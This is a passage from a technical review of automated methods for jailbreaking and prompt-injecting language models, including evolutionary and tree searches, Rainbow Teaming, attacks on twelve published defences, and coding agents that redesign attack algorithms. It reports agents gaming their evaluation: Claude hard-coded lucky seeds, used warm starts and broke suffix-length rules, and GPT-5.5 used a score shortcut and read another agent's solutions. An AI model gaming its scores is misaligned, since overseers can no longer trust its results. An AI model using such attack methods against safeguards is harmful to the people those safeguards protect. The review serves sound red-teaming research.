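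The comparison of success rates has a complication. Morasso and colleagues noticed that TAP's instructions to the attacker model, which specify how the target's reply should open, were making the candidates more alike. They removed that line from the persona search but apparently not from the single beam. The table gives success rates with average queries in brackets:

| Attacker model | One beam | Six persona beams, line kept | Six persona beams, line removed |
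|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% (56) | 96.6% (133) | 97.3% (90) |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% (37) | 81.2% (262) | 98.7% (169) |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% (69) | 89.2% (222) | 98.0% (136) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% (30) | 98.0% (130) | 100% (88) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% (53) | 95.2% (144) | 99.3% (99) |

The middle column is the fairer comparison. The persona search still had a large lead with three of the attacker models, but with Granite 3.3 8B it did worse than one beam and used seven times as many queries.

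It also had a much larger budget. With a branching factor of 3 and a width of 10, one beam can send 3 + 9 + 27 + 7 × 30 = 249 queries, and six can send 1,494. There was no control run of six ordinary TAP beams without personas. If attempts were independent, six beams that each succeed 57.7% of the time would together succeed on 99.4% of goals. The figure would be lower if some goals were harder than others, but repetition alone could account for much of the gain. Morasso and colleagues compare the number of successful candidates per query with a projected baseline of several TAP beams, which they extrapolated from a single-beam result instead of running. Llama 3.3 70B beat the projection, Mixtral roughly matched it, and the Granite models scaled poorly as the number of personas grew.

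The ablation suggests that the strategy cards, rather than the separate beams, were the main reason for the higher success rate. Adding the cards to a single beam raised success by 34.7 percentage points with Llama 3.3 70B and 7.3 with Granite 3.3 8B, compared with 39.6 and 10 for the full method. Personas without the cards mostly increased the number of successful candidates per goal, by 1.42 with Llama and 0.42 with Granite. For a tester who needs only one success per goal, better instructions in one beam seem to provide most of the benefit. Separate beams are more useful for collecting varied examples to train a defence, though an archive that enforces variety is another option.

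Using six personas didn't prevent repetition either. Morasso and colleagues tried adding a filter that drops candidates whose text embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.75. It removed 35% of candidates per round with Llama 3.3 70B and 44% with Granite 3.3 8B. With Llama, success fell from 97.3% to 94.6%, and the attack used about a third fewer queries. With Granite, success fell from 98.7% to 87.3%. They describe the loss in success as minimal, which fits only the Llama result. Near-copies of a failed candidate sometimes succeed, especially if the attacker model generates few distinct alternatives.

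### Pruning whole conversations

PAIR and TAP send each candidate to the target model as a fresh message. A multi-turn attack instead builds on the target's earlier replies, so the candidates it keeps or drops are whole conversations. *Tempest* (2025) grows a tree in which each level is one turn. It writes several possible next messages for every open conversation and drops conversations in which the target has conceded little or nothing. It also collects small concessions from all the branches for use in later messages, so some information from a dropped conversation can still be used. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, ran this search with up to six conversations per goal and five turns in each, pruning low-scoring conversations at each level.

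Scores matter more for this kind of pruning, and are harder to get right. A yes-or-no judge would give nearly every unfinished conversation a no, so its scores couldn't be used to rank them. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) had this problem in a tree search over partly written replies, and changed its judge to grade how promising each reply looked. To save time, it first runs a quick check for refusals, and the slower judge scores only the replies that pass.

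Graded scores still favour conversations that make early progress. If a tester spends two turns discussing board games before asking the shop's chatbot about the knight, the chatbot concedes nothing in those turns, so they score zero. *Tempest*'s rule would drop that conversation before the tester reached the question, and keep one in which the chatbot had revealed a minor detail but would reveal nothing more.

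## An archive of varied candidates for testing defences

Beam and tree searches keep the highest-scoring candidates, which are often near-copies of one another. Evolutionary searches keep a larger pool, called a population, and some reserve places for candidates that score worse but differ from the rest. Nasr and colleagues used this kind of search to test published defences.

### A population with elites

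Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, used a genetic algorithm to find jailbreaks that read like ordinary text. The population starts as many rewordings of one prompt that people had written by hand. The attacker needs the target model's loss, and each round has five steps:

1. Compute the loss of every candidate.
2. Copy the best 10%, the elites, unchanged into the next round.
3. Fill the other places by drawing parents at random, with chances proportional to e^(−loss). A candidate with a loss of 1.0 is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one with a loss of 2.0.
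4. With a probability of 50%, swap sentences between two parents (crossover).
5. With a probability of 1%, have a language model reword the result (mutation).

The elites pass through each round unchanged, so the best loss never gets worse, as it can in GCG's printed algorithm. The search runs for up to 100 rounds. A second version also scores each word by the average loss of the candidates that contain it, and swaps better-scoring words into other candidates.

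On Llama 2 7B, the handwritten prompt alone succeeded on 2.3% of goals. A basic genetic algorithm that started from a plainer prompt and mutated by swapping synonyms reached 27.3%. Starting from the handwritten prompt raised this to 41.5%, rewording with a language model raised it to 56.2%, and adding the word scores raised it to 60.8%.

Much of the gain credited to language-model mutation may come from a better starting population, which the language model also writes. The gain is surprisingly large for a mutation that happens 1% of the time. In a separate test on 100 goals, a population of language-model rewordings succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 33% for one made by swapping synonyms.

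### One survivor per cell

A genetic algorithm can still fill its population with near-copies, since the best candidates have the most descendants. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presents MAP-Elites, a method designed for problems such as robot design, which prevents this by keeping candidates in a grid called an archive. The user chooses the features that define the grid, such as a robot's height and weight, and the method searches for the fastest robot in each cell. In each round it picks a random robot from the archive, alters it, and measures the new robot's features and speed. The new robot goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot.

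Take again the tester who wants a chatbot to answer a question about the weather in rhyme. The features are the candidate's length and its form, and a higher score is better. After seven candidates, A to G, the archive looks like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Question | E scores 7 (A scored 6 and B scored 5, both discarded) | C scores 4 |
| Letter | G scores 3 (D scored 2, discarded) | F scores 1 |

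A search that kept the four highest-scoring candidates would hold E, A, B and C, three of which are short questions. The archive discards A, which scored 6, and keeps F, which scored 1, because F is the only long letter. If the attacker model later turns F into a short question that scores 9, that child replaces E. If F never produces a useful child, the search will have wasted about a quarter of its rounds on F, because it picks parents at random.

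Mouret and Clune argue that the best way to find a good solution for one cell is often to build on a solution from a different cell. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did.

### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied MAP-Elites to attacks on language models. Their main archive has 100 cells, for ten categories of harm and ten styles of asking. A round works as follows:

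1. Pick a random parent from the archive.
2. Pick the cell that the new candidate should fill, favouring cells whose occupants do badly.
3. Have the attacker model rewrite the parent once for each feature of that cell.
4. Discard the result before querying the target model if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. Otherwise, have a judge compare the target's reply with the reply to the cell's current occupant. The winner keeps the cell.

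Rainbow Teaming assigns a candidate's features before generating it, whereas the original MAP-Elites measures them afterwards. Assigning them first avoids classification errors and keeps the attacker model from skipping whole categories, but nothing in the loop checks whether a candidate belongs in its cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues also ran the search on a harmless task, finding trivia questions that Llama 2 7B gets wrong and Llama 2 70B gets right. Asked for the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*, for example, the smaller model answered "USS Enterprise". This archive had 400 cells, one for each combination of ten topics, four question words and ten lengths. A question that split the models this way scored 1, and one that didn't could fill an empty cell with a score of 0.1.

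The full search filled 97% of the cells and averaged a score of 0.91. A version that wrote every question from scratch filled 90% and averaged 0.79. If those averages cover only the filled cells, about 90% and 77% of the stored questions worked, respectively. Both versions filled an archive, so the difference is good evidence that building on earlier candidates helps. In the safety tests, the full search also beat a version that rewrote candidates only within their own cells, so moving between cells helped too.

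Rainbow Teaming's attack success rate is the share of stored candidates that succeed, so it isn't comparable with TAP's, which is the share of test goals achieved. Rainbow Teaming's rate was about 92% for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B after 2,000 rounds. At the usual batch size of 16, those rounds take up to 32,000 calls to the target model, or 320 per cell, close to TAP's maximum of 340 per goal. They also take about 64,000 calls to the attacker model and 128,000 to the judge.

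The grid alone doesn't guarantee variety, because one effective candidate can spread to many cells with small changes. Removing the similarity filter in step 4 raised the success rate on Llama 2 7B from 92% to 99%, but it also raised a measure of overlap between the stored candidates from 0.42 to 0.79 (1 means they share all their phrases).

Samvelyan and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 of the candidates they had found. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3% on 300 others they had held out. A new search against the trained model reached 39%, so testing with only the old candidates would have made the model seem almost immune.

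### The search in *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues found the same kind of gap in published defences. They built their search on OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to improve computer programs over many rounds.

The search stores its candidates on separate islands, populations that develop side by side. It keeps elites in a MAP-Elites grid whose cells are ranges of length and diversity. In each round, the search draws some elites and random past candidates. The attacker model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads them along with their scores and the target's responses, then writes new candidates. The defended system processes these, and a judge, which Nasr and colleagues call a critic, rates each result from 1 to 10.

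Length and diversity describe a candidate less fully than Rainbow Teaming's features do. Two candidates with quite different approaches can be similar in length and diversity and so compete for the same cell. The islands reduce the risk of losing one of them, since a candidate that would lose its cell on one island may hold the same cell on another.

### Why a yes-or-no score gives the search little to work with

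Nasr and colleagues rejected the simplest score, the yes-or-no result of the final success test, because it essentially turns the search into random trial. As with TAP's yes-or-no judge, all candidates tie until the first success, and with a single goal, that success ends the search. The scores therefore never help identify a near miss to use as the next parent. Under the MAP-Elites rule, a new candidate must beat the occupant to replace it, so ties also keep the archive from changing.

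In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) used a score with only a few levels. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every stored candidate scored 0.4, the level for an ambiguous reply, and 30 rounds brought no improvement.

The argument has two limits. First, an attacker model that reads the target's replies can learn from their wording even if every attempt scores a no, which may be why TAP did as well with a yes-or-no judge as with a finer scale. Second, a search for many successes continues after the first and can build on it. Rainbow Teaming's trivia search used a nearly yes-or-no score but still benefited from its archive, because questions that worked in one cell could become parents for other cells.

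### Results on 12 defences

The 12 defences add instructions to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, filter suspicious text, or rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each one, so the results don't show which attack is best.

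Reinforcement learning, which updates the attacker model's weights, produced the results for four defences. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, compared with 96% for GCG, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the target model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy.

The evolutionary search and human testers both took on the other eight. These tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to divert an AI agent from its user's task. The fixed test is a single attack template that comes with the benchmark, and the search could use up to 800 queries per scenario. These are the success rates for two of the target models, both from 2025:

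| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed test | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed test | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
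| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, is a specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B. The fixed test succeeded against it 5% of the time, while the search succeeded 96% of the time.

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed test gives the undefended model the same perfect result as every defence, so it can't show whether a defence helps. The search does show differences. PIGuard lowered the search's success rate by 29 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26 on GPT-5 Mini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed, from 74% to 39% and from 72% to 54% respectively. Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini but lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini by 28 points. Nasr and colleagues ran the search once per scenario and report high variance between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

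Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, found a similar gap with three general-purpose prompt optimisers. The average danger score of Qwen 3 8B's replies rose from 0.09 on fixed prompts to 0.79 after optimisation. The optimisers were trying to raise this same score, so the increase may overstate the real change.

It is harder to tell how much of the gap in Nasr and colleagues' results comes from adapting to the defence. The fixed test makes one attempt with an old template, while the search makes up to 800 attempts with a strong attacker model and gets the responses and the filters' confidence scores as feedback. No control had the same attacker model write 800 candidates without feedback.

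The query counts suggest that such a control would have done well in some cases. Against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches needed no more than 13 queries. The search samples eight candidates per round, so if all eight are new, the 13th query falls in the second round. Feedback had more time to matter against GPT-5 Mini, where the median ranged from 38 to 110 queries depending on the defence. Success usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that extra queries would be better used for parallel searches than for longer ones.

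### People against the search

More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and 29 of its scenarios were also used to test the search. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 20 of the 29 (69%), using up to 800 queries per scenario.

Nasr and colleagues plot success against the number of queries and conclude that people were more efficient than the search, with the best participant needing as few as 50 queries. But they treat all participants as a single attacker, who succeeds if any of them does, and they seem to count queries per person. Up to about 500 people tried each scenario, so a budget of 50 queries could mean as many as 25,000 in total, while the search had one run with no restarts. A large group of independent attackers would look strong even if most of its members were weak, by the repeated-attempt arithmetic from the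 first section.

Comparing the search with individuals is fairer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in about 75% of them, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. This comparison is still loose, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. It shows that a skilled person could match or beat this search in 2025, but not that people in general could.

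The participants also didn't know that a defence might be in place, so their successes came from feedback and experience rather than from studying a particular defence's design.

### Raising the score without succeeding

A search improves whatever its score measures, which may not be what the tester wants. Nasr and colleagues give an example from their reinforcement-learning attack on StruQ, which was separate from their evolutionary search. The attack tested whether planted text could make the target model output a chosen term, and the score was based on the probability the target model assigned to that term. The attacker model could choose the term as well as the text around it. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised the score without showing whether the defence worked.

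They checked all their reported successes by hand for this kind of problem, and they advise testers to look at what an attack does instead of relying on one automatic score.

Samvelyan and colleagues measured a similar effect in Rainbow Teaming. They tested a version in which a new candidate replaced the stored one whenever Llama Guard, a safety classifier, gave the reply to the new candidate a higher probability of being unsafe. This version did better than the usual one when Llama Guard judged the final archive, but worse when GPT-4 did. The stored candidates soon reached the maximum score of 1.0, and the archive rarely changed after that.

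A judge that compares two replies has no maximum score, so the archive can keep changing. Samvelyan and colleagues take the continued replacements as a sign of improvement, and the higher GPT-4 rating supports that conclusion. But a judge forced to choose between two equally good replies will sometimes pick the new one, so the number of replacements isn't evidence of improvement.

### Whether the choice of algorithm matters

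Nasr and colleagues doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm has a large effect. They tried an island algorithm with a MAP-Elites grid and a simpler algorithm with a single pool. The island algorithm did better in a few settings, so the researchers used it for everything else without tuning. They give no figures for the comparison.

*Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment* offers some indirect support. Its search assembles candidates from ready-made blocks, without gradients or an attacker model, and blocks that repeatedly score well return to the pool as new named blocks. Six experiments on Llama 3 8B used the same search with different pools. A curated pool of 5,000 tokens produced 40 new named blocks, and a random pool of the same size produced none.

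Changing the material therefore made a large difference with the same algorithm, but this doesn't show that changing the algorithm would have made a small one. The pool probably also matters more here than in Nasr and colleagues' search, because this search can only recombine what is in the pool, whereas an attacker model can write something new. Still, AutoDAN also gained a lot from a better starting population. *An evolutionary black-box framework for adversarial prompt generation in large language models* (Sun and Karafili, 2026) likewise presents a new way of filling the starting population to cope with a limited number of queries.

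Shelar and Desell (2025), in *ToxSearch*, compared 12 ways of making new candidates, called operators, in a search for questions that draw toxic replies from Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the search ten times. A candidate counted as an elite if its score was at least 70% of the best so far. Five of the operators show the range:

| Operator | Invalid candidates | Elites among all attempts | Elites among valid, new candidates |
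|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 4.8% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 12.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| Paraphrase the question | 40.2% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Write a new question from the ten best so far | 44.0% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Join similar sentences from two parents | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.7% |

Shelar and Desell recommend small word changes as the best use of a limited budget, because they give steady results and few invalid candidates. But writing new candidates from the ten best produced the most elites by either count. Many of this operator's invalid candidates came from the attacker model refusing to write anything usable. If those refusals never reached the target model, they used none of the query budget, and the operator found elites about twice as often per query as the word changes did. The ranking is uncertain either way. Only one of the 66 pairwise comparisons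 of elites among all attempts was statistically significant, and it didn't involve this operator.

*ToxSearch* also contains evidence that the choice of algorithm matters. With every operator, new candidates scored lower on average than the parents they were compared with, so the search could improve only by selecting the exceptions. The kind of selection seems to have mattered too. Early versions kept a fixed-size population, which quickly converged on one topic and found no toxic replies. Shelar and Desell then let the population grow and removed only candidates that scored below 3% of the best score. They don't give results for the early versions, so this evidence is anecdotal, but the difference they describe is substantial.

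Both views could be right, but for different attacker models. *ToxSearch* used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, which mostly made the single change it was told to make. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads several past attempts with their scores and can ignore the bad ones, so it does some of the selecting itself. Testing this would require running the same two algorithms with both a weak and a strong attacker model, on equal budgets.

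The language model that writes the candidates may also limit their variety, whatever the algorithm keeps. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) ran 150 chains, with 50 different instructions, in which a language model altered a small computer program 300 times in a row. The median chain produced only about ten distinct program structures, and the model returned to the same programs far more often than a traditional random operator did. An archive can't store variety that the attacker model never produces, which is a good reason to tell the model which cell to fill, as Rainbow Teaming does.

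## AI agents that redesign the search

In the searches described so far, people wrote the rules for proposing candidates and choosing which to keep. An AI agent that can write code can search over those rules as well. It writes a search algorithm, runs it, then writes another based on the loss the first one reached.

In *Claudini*, published in March 2026 and last revised in November, Alexander Panfilov and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and three other agents. They adapted autoresearch, a loop that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had also released in March. According to *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the agent in Karpathy's version can edit one program but not the file that scores it, and keeps only changes that improve the score.

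### A fixed budget for each algorithm

The main experiments used the task described earlier, making a model output ten random tokens. The agent could read the code of 33 earlier methods and could run 100 experiments. In each experiment, it wrote a new algorithm or changed the settings of an existing one, then ran it on Qwen 2.5 7B.

Every algorithm gets the same amount of computation. Panfilov and colleagues count a forward pass as 2 × parameters × tokens and a backward pass as twice that. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a 15-token suffix and a ten-token output, a forward pass costs

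2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 25 = 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations

The final tests allowed 10¹⁷ operations per search, enough for about 286,000 such passes. That is slightly more than a full GCG run uses.

The budget doesn't include the resources used to design the algorithm. One of the agents, GPT-5.5, read and wrote 260 million tokens during its run. Excluding these resources is reasonable when comparing finished algorithms, since anyone can reuse them, but it means the comparison can't show which design method uses fewer resources.

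The researchers also tuned the older methods with Optuna, a standard program that searches for good settings, such as the learning rate, without changing the algorithm. Optuna had 100 trials for each of 25 methods, 2,500 in total. The agent had far fewer trials, but it could abandon a weak method after one attempt.

### What the best algorithms are made of

Claude's best algorithms build on a method called ADC, which Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, introduced. GCG always has one definite token at each position of the suffix. ADC allows a weighted mixture, such as 60% "blue" and 40% "green", so ordinary gradient descent can shift the weights a little at a time. Real input can't contain mixtures, so ADC gradually narrows them. The number of tokens it may mix at each position is

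S = e^w

where w is the number of tokens in the chosen output that the model currently gets wrong. With two wrong, each position can mix about seven tokens. With none wrong, it must settle on one.

Gradient descent can get stuck, so Hu and colleagues run 16 random starts in parallel and stop as soon as one succeeds. The starts don't exchange information. At three passes per step and up to 5,000 steps, they use at most 240,000 passes in total, about 93% as many as GCG.

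Claude combined ADC with LSGM, an existing technique that scales down part of the gradient as it flows back through the model. Kimi K2.6, another of the four agents, arrived at the same combination in a separate run. Both agents also reduced the number of starts from 16, one to six and the other to eight. With a fixed budget, six starts get about 2.7 times as many steps each as 16 would. BOSS instead increased the number of starts, splitting one long GCG run into ten short ones. Both changes could be right, since the best number of starts may lie between one and 16 and probably differs between algorithms.

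### What to do with a run that stalls

A run stalls when its loss stops improving. With independent starts, the search just hopes that another run does better. Claude also tried three rules that intervene:

- Copy the best run over the worst one.
- Count the steps since a run last improved, and randomly replace some of its tokens when the count reaches a limit. This random change is called a perturbation.
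- Do the same, but first restore the best state that the run has saved.

Suppose a run reaches a loss of 1.4, drifts up to 2.3 and stays there (the numbers are invented). The second rule perturbs the state at 2.3. The third goes back to the state at 1.4 and perturbs that, so it has the same advantages and drawbacks that a buffer has compared with a beam. Copying the best run has a different drawback, the loss of variety. Unless something random separates the copy from the original, both will follow nearly the same path and the search will repeat most of the computation.

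These rules have a long history outside language models. *Iterated Local Search* describes methods that repeatedly perturb a good solution and improve the result. It reports that even a naive version does much better than random restarts, and that its searches run much faster. According to *Parameter-less Optimization with the Extended Compact Genetic Algorithm and Iterated Local Search*, the perturbation must be large enough to escape the current solution but small enough that the method doesn't become random restarting. In a 15-token suffix, for example, the search may undo a change to one token, and replacing all 15 is the same as starting again.

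Panfilov and colleagues seem generous in calling these escape rules the main source of genuinely new ideas from the agents. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) introduced PGD, which already returned to its best solution after a set number of steps without improvement, and PGD was one of the 33 methods the agent could read. Claude added a perturbation after the return, which is a standard step in iterated local search.

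### A history of attempts

These are some of the versions Claude wrote, with the best loss each reached on the development strings. "Tuned variants" is the number of later versions that changed only the settings.

| Version | Design | Tuned variants | Best loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GCG with several starts, momentum, LSGM and other additions | 1 | 5.24 |
| 3 | GCG with one start, momentum and LSGM | 1 | 4.15 |
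| 6 | ADC with LSGM | 7 | 0.54 |
| 9 | PGD with LSGM | 0 | 8.66 |
| 19 | ADC, adding up the losses of the starts instead of averaging them | 3 | 9.11 |
| 26 | Versions 6 and 19 combined | 46 | 0.12 |
| 46 | ADC, copying the best run over the worst | 0 | 1.57 |
| 86 | ADC, perturbing stalled runs | 21 | 0.37 |
| 90 | ADC, restoring the best state before perturbing | 5 | 0.90 |

Claude wasn't running a controlled experiment, so the last three rows of the table don't show that copying is worse than perturbing, or that restoring the best state does harm. Claude tried copying once and dropped it, but tuned the perturbation rule 21 times. ADC is very sensitive to its settings, so a single attempt is weak evidence of how well a rule works.

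Taking the best of many variants also favors the design with the most variants. If 47 equally good variants had measured losses that varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest would look about 0.2 better than it really was. The versions also differ in other ways. Version 46 is listed as ADC with copying, but ADC alone ends with a loss of 8.62 on this model, so version 46 must have inherited other improvements. A proper ablation would add one rule at a time to the same base and tune each design equally.

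None of the three escape rules beat the earlier record of 0.12, so there is no sign that they helped on this task. The record came from recombination and tuning. At least 87 of the 124 versions changed only settings. (The paper gives the budget as 100 experiments but counts 124 versions in this run.) Even the structural change in version 26 is close to tuning, since summing the losses instead of averaging them has the same effect as raising the learning rate.

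Version 19 had one of the worst losses in the run, but Claude could still reuse its main idea. A loop that deletes every unsuccessful edit would have lost the code. The benefit may have been small here, mainly in making it easier to change the number of starts without readjusting the learning rate.

In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) ran a more controlled comparison on a different kind of attack, in which the agent sees only the target model's text. They gave the same agent the same starting program and 30 experiments under three sets of rules. The agent did best when it could rewrite the whole program, worse when it could only add techniques and tune, and worst when it could only tune. Structural changes can evidently matter more than they seem to have for Claude, perhaps because Claude started with a library that already contained most of the useful parts.

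### The starting library and the other agents

Claude did much worse without that library. Its best loss was 2.12 when it started with GCG alone, compared with 0.12 with the full library, even though the agents could use the internet. Optuna reached 1.70 by tuning the strongest older method, so a simple program with a strong starting method did better than a capable agent without one.

GPT-5.5 mostly kept tuning GCG in this restricted test and made little progress. It also found a Claude run using the same processors, read Claude's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped GPT-5.5's run and resumed it from an earlier point.

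With the full library, the four agents had these losses on Qwen. None of the algorithms had seen the held-out strings during development.

| Agent | Development strings | Held-out strings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, without the shortcut described below | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Strongest older method, tuned with Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |

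Claude's lead over Kimi disappeared on the held-out strings. GPT-5.5's lead over the tuned older method shrank from 0.64 to 0.35, and with standard deviations above 1, the remaining lead may be due to chance. A different tuned method reached 2.24 on the held-out strings, which narrows the gap further. GLM 5.1 did worse than ordinary tuning on both sets.

### Which gains survived

A tougher test is whether an algorithm developed on one model works on others. Panfilov and colleagues ran Claude's algorithms and the older methods on five models, using held-out strings. The agent runs had never used two of the models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. MAC adds momentum to GCG by averaging the gradient over recent rounds.

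| Algorithm | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| MAC, tuned | 4.36 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 0.87 | 2.36 | 2.74 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 | 6.03 |
| Claude, version 15 | 0.63 | 4.39 | 3.11 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1.88 |
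| Claude, version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

Version 15 is the best variant of version 6, and version 82 is the best variant of version 26. From version 15 to version 82, Claude cut the loss on the development strings from 0.54 to 0.12. Much of that gain carried over to new strings on Qwen, where the loss fell from 0.63 to 0.27. On the other four models, the average loss did not improve: it was 2.20 for version 15 and 2.25 for version 82. So the 67 versions after version 15 mostly made the algorithm better at attacking Qwen.

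The step from the older methods to ADC with LSGM held up better, though unevenly. On Llama 3 8B, both of Claude's versions did far better than any tuned older method. On Llama 2 7B, tuned GCG beat everything Claude designed, and even untuned GCG did slightly better than the ADC-based versions. On Gemma 2 2B, plain, untuned ADC did best. Without Qwen, tuned MAC averages 2.33, only slightly worse than Claude's two versions.

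Optuna also overfitted, apparently to Qwen. Its tuning of ADC lowered the loss on Qwen but raised it on all four other models. The comparison lacks a control in which Optuna tunes ADC with LSGM. This would show how much of Claude's lead came from finding that combination and how much from choosing better settings than Optuna would have.

Algorithms developed on the random-token task also did better than tuned older methods in prompt-injection tests on a model trained to resist such attacks.

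### Raising the score without a better algorithm

GPT-5.5 found a shortcut within eight attempts. The suffix is longer than the ten tokens the model has to output, so a search can start from a suffix that already contains them. The model tends to repeat them, as in the attack on StruQ, so the loss starts low. This version had a loss of 0.09 on the development strings and 0.04 on the held-out ones, the lowest of any agent. The held-out strings couldn't expose the shortcut because it works for any string. The version fell behind tuned older methods only when the researchers tried it on a different task. They told the agent not to use the shortcut and left the version out of the main comparison.

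Claude exploited the score in other ways during a separate run against a safety classifier. Ordinary improvements had lowered the development loss to 1.19. From about version 95, Claude began gaming the evaluation. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky seeds, the numbers that determine a search's random starting tokens. Writing the best seeds into the algorithm lowered the loss to 0.60. Claude then began each search from the previous search's final suffix, a warm start, and the loss fell to 0.03. Of the 189 versions in this run, 92 relied on seeds or warm starts, and the gains didn't carry over to held-out tests.

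A warm start is misleading when comparing algorithms because it gets around the computation budget. If each of 50 runs continues from the one before, the last suffix has had 50 times the permitted computation. Its low loss reflects this longer search and is not evidence that the algorithm is better. A warm start is still a good way to continue a search for one particular output.

Testing on held-out data exposes seeds and warm starts, because they only help with the strings the agent has practised on. Shin (2026) recommends held-out tests and a log of every attempt for agents that search for better ways to combine economic forecasts. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) warns that an agent can also tailor its solution to a held-out score if it can work out how the score is computed. GPT-5.5's shortcut is similar. Testing on several different tasks offers more protection. Anthropic takes a similar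 approach with agents that look for ways to fix alignment failures, scoring them on three to five benchmarks from different sources and keeping others in reserve.

Selecting agents by score doesn't always make them more likely to exploit how they are scored. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) repeatedly selected agents by their benchmark scores, then gave them the unrelated task of speeding up code. Later agents exploited the speed measurement less often than earlier ones. The study couldn't identify which changes to the agents were responsible.

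### A minimum test for defences

Panfilov and colleagues argue that every new defence should have to withstand this kind of automated redesign, and that claims of robustness aren't credible otherwise. There is a good case for this, because defence papers often test against old attacks with default settings, and tuning alone lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26. The agents ran on subscriptions costing between $20 and $200, although each run also needed five data-centre processors. Stronger agents are now available and would probably do better.

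The test needs the target model's weights, because the algorithms the agents found use gradients. Developers can run it on their own models, but outsiders testing a commercial service usually can't. Some search is still possible with only the loss, as RAL showed, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found that methods rank in much the same order by jailbreak success as by loss. But ADC, the basis of Claude's best algorithms, can't run on the loss alone. Gautam and colleagues show that an agent can redesign an attack from text alone, which makes a version of the test possible for hosted models, though their results don't measure how much weaker that version is.

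Failing the test also doesn't prove that a deployed system is vulnerable. The searches in *Claudini* edit token numbers directly, and some of the resulting suffixes change when converted to text and back. An ordinary user can only send text, so some successful attacks may be impossible to submit.

Passing a test is weak evidence of robustness unless the tester says which agent, library and budget they used. A developer who relied on GLM 5.1 would have run a weaker attack than one who tuned the older methods, and the same would have been true of Claude on Llama 2 7B. At a minimum, a test should therefore include both thoroughly tuned older attacks and the attacks the agent designs. The earlier version of *Claudini* reported a success rate of at most 10% for existing methods against the safety classifier, while the revised version reports only that it was below 50%.

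## One-shot changes, random retries and learned selection

The searches described so far keep candidates and build on them. An attacker can instead change each input once, try random variants until one works, or learn which ingredients tend to work and assemble a new candidate from them each time. Keeping candidates is worthwhile only if it works better than these methods with the same resources.

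### One attempt after a long preparation

A one-shot method changes the input once and uses no feedback from the target model. The simplest kind is a fixed rewrite, such as turning every question about the weather into a couplet in the hope of a rhymed answer. It takes one query per goal, plus the work of finding the rewrite. Someone who tried 200 rewrites and published the best one has run a search, even if later users never see it.

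Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained a language model to write a different suffix for each request. Training alternates between two steps:

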